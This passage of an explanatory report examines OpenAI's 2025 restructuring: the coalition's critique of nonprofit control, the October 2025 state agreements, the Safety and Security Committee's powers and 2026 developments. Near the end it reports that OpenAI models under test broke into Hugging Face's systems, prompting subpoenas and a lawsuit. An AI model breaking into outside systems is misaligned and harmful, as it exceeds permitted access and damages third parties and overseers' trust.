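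The Not For Private Gain coalition proposed a better test, which was whether the nonprofit's stake and warrant together roughly matched the expected value of its old claims, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. The coalition would have been pleased with a match but thought it unlikely. Nobody can run the test publicly without knowing the terms of the caps and the size of the warrant.

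At the 2026 trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value both in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and in the 2025 recapitalization. He said it had not adequately evaluated what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove certain facts. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, pointed to the nonprofit's $200 billion stake and asked whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job.

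John Coates of Harvard Law School, an expert for OpenAI, testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. According to Wang, Coates said Schizer had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions. This seriously weakens the claim that the nonprofit lost value, because showing a loss requires comparing what it gave up with what it got. The lack of analysis matters less to Schizer's complaint that the board failed to evaluate the exchange properly. OpenAI responds to that complaint that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Jackson's question did not address fairness, because a charity is entitled to fair value for its assets however rich it already is.

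## The dispute over what nonprofit control means

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, but did not say what powers that involved. A week later, five members of the coalition Not For Private Gain argued in a letter to Jennings and Bonta that ordinary shareholder control would protect the mission much less than the 2019 structure had. OpenAI's lawyers described the planned powers in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, and the two states settled the terms in October.

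### The six safeguards

Not For Private Gain (2025), the letter of 12 May, conceded that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" and took it as a sign that the nonprofit's board was open to outside concerns. The signatories included Page Hedley and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations. Because they had few details, they assessed what Delaware law would require if OpenAI added no terms of its own. This assumption made their verdicts harsh, though OpenAI could have answered them by publishing its terms.

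A table in the letter listed six safeguards of the 2019 structure and whether each would remain. The version below adds the outcome in October.

| Safeguard of the 2019 structure | May 2025 plan, as the coalition read it | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the mission | Not by default | In safety and security decisions only |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Not by default | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, who have less power over the business |
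| Profit cap, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No | No |
| Majority-independent board | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | No |
| Charter promise to stop and assist | Unknown | The PBC adopts the Charter as its principles |

The loss of the nonprofit's claim to AGI was serious. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it at all. In its November 2025 statement, the Not For Private Gain coalition noted that Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, and that the nonprofit can now influence how AGI is used only through safety decisions and the choice of directors. The coalition accepted that the old rule would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

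OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it survived in a weak form. The PBC must publish the Charter, which contains the promise, and use its principles. But the coalition pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has not put it there.

### What the PBC's directors must put first

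The coalition's most basic objection was that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whoever appointed them. A director chosen by the nonprofit might decide that this duty required favoring profit in a particular case. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would face the same decision under the same duty. The coalition therefore wanted the PBC's certificate to state that directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter.

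OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May in response to the charities' April petition, not directly to the coalition. Their letter nevertheless confirmed the coalition's premise by acknowledging that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests". The lawyers presented this as a way to make the company accountable to investors and others while the nonprofit kept it faithful to its mission. They offered no term that would put the mission first, so the letter did not resolve the coalition's objection.

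The attorneys general later obtained part of what the coalition wanted. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with the nonprofit, describes a clause in the PBC's certificate that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general secured the same rule. If a model's safeguards needed another month of work, for example, the directors could not treat lost sales as a reason to avoid the delay. When setting prices or planning a share sale, they would normally weigh shareholders' interests alongside the mission.

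The protection the clause offers depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the agreement does not define. A military contract, for example, might be classed as an ordinary sale or as a security decision. The coalition later asked whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The coalition also regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may conflict with the mission.

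### Choosing directors and running the company

A controlling shareholder normally has much less power than the nonprofit had as manager of the business under the 2019 structure. The coalition quoted *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that a voting majority "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". Press reports in early May suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could even dismiss the PBC's directors. The coalition asked that the nonprofit have all the powers in the old operating agreement, including the power to dismiss executives, and that it be protected against dilution.

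OpenAI's lawyers had a better answer to this objection. They said the nonprofit would be able to choose and remove the PBC's directors and veto significant decisions, including a change of mission or a sale of the company. Directors whom the nonprofit could remove at any time would have good reason to listen to it, and the vetoes would stop the PBC from abandoning its purpose outright.

This only partly met the objection. The nonprofit could punish a bad decision or block a few rare ones, but it could not make the everyday decisions. If the PBC's board wanted to release a dangerous model, the powers in the 15 May letter would have let the nonprofit replace the directors but not directly stop the release.

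The October terms closed that gap for safety. The PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risks fall within the thresholds for release. Its members sit on the nonprofit's board. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend that board's meetings.

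The nonprofit's other powers depend on a special class of shares called Class N. While it holds them, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to:

- amend its governance guidelines or its stated mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares or, with exceptions, other shares that carry a vote on directors;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

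The PBC must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The nonprofit can remove the PBC's directors, but so can the PBC's shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. In any twelve months, shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board. The coalition feared that these shareholders would remove directors they thought cared too much about the mission. The danger looks small for now. If every share counts equally and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the nonprofit's stake were diluted to 15%, the figure would be about 78%. The nonprofit would also choose the replacements.

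The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. The nonprofit's board can dismiss the PBC's directors, but in October 2025 all its members except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, were PBC directors themselves. The agreement requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards about their duties to each. The PBC's own chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

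Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors proved loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power over appointments would be "effectively meaningless" as a check on the company and would instead protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. This shows that the arrangement can serve management as well as the mission, but it does not prove that OpenAI kept nonprofit control to fend off the bid.

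### How far the states can reach

The coalition's remaining objection was that if the nonprofit's board lost power over the business, the attorneys general would lose it too, because they oversee the business through that board. The coalition suggested either keeping the nonprofit's powers strong or writing an equally strong system of outside enforcement into the PBC's certificate.

OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about the extent of Bonta's authority, writing that there was little to gain from it while the two sides were cooperating. The October agreement instead gave his office rights by contract:

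- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet it every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its own Class N rights.
- Bonta can hire experts to review such a change, at the nonprofit's reasonable expense.

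The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the agreement, and neither party can end it alone. The notice requirement gives the state three weeks to object or go to court, but does not give it a veto.

Not For Private Gain concluded that the states' legal authority had narrowed but that they might oversee OpenAI more in practice. The states now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings, whereas under the 2019 structure they would have supervised OpenAI actively only if they chose to use their powers. This assessment is fair, though much of what the states learn at the meetings may never become public.

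### The critics' verdicts

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission", but called it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Both judgments are reasonable, because the first compares the restructuring with the 2019 structure rather than the December plan.

Hedley described the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings". These are the points where the states went furthest beyond what OpenAI had publicly offered in May. The coalition was less satisfied with the requirement for a majority of independent directors, because the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent.

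Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further. In a statement cited by the coalition, it called the restructuring "impermissible" because the plan subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit company. The nonprofit formally controls the company, so the accusation is convincing only if the directors who sit on both boards favor the company.

Musk was pursuing his own objections in court. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the conversion but offered an early trial. The May announcement did not satisfy Musk, and his lawyers took the case to trial the following year. In May 2026, the jury found that he had brought his claims too late, so the verdict did not settle whether they had merit.

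### Nonprofit control in 2026

The trial produced some of the best public evidence of how the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested model delays, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. In a review of OpenAI's compliance that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee acted. The testimony shows that the committee has real power, but not whether that power would hold if a delay threatened a major release.

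Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a narrow question about research, but the coalition thought his description ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. The coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Without such staff, a committee of part-time directors would depend heavily on the company for the information it needs to question the company's decisions.

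The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three of the October terms: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The ratings are based on incomplete information, since OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority. In July OpenAI had also added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

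Later in September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, became the second director to serve only the nonprofit. The October terms had set a one-year deadline for having a second such director. Delaware had asked for two, including Kolter, and Christiano's appointment plainly meets that condition. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. If so, one of the directors on both boards should have left the PBC's board.

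In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director willing to write this publicly makes the committee more independent. The balance of the full board has changed less, because nine people still sit on both boards, according to a reader who commented on the statement. Another reader asked whether the board would be a meaningful check in practice, and a third argued that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, before any release that the committee could halt. The committee's remit includes model development, but the agreement does not explicitly mention a power to stop training.

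The Class N shares make the nonprofit's formal control more secure than its 26% stake alone would. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its entire stake and still control the PBC's board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wants US securities regulators to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this arrangement before it sells shares to the public. Because this control does not depend on the stake, new share issues would not dilute the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, a question OpenAI had left open on 5 May. But only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, so this protection also depends on the directors who sit on both boards.

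In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported one from Delaware on 2 November. Both states were therefore willing to investigate OpenAI after accepting its restructuring. The subpoenas do not establish that the nonprofit failed in its oversight, and the coalition could not determine whether the committee had known of earlier warning signs.

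On 16 November, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he accused them of violating California's Unfair Competition Law and asked the court to end a public nuisance. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

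The suit shows that California can act against the PBC without going through the nonprofit, so the states have more power over the business than the coalition's May 2025 letter implied. But Bonta is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a court need not decide whether the directors put the mission first.
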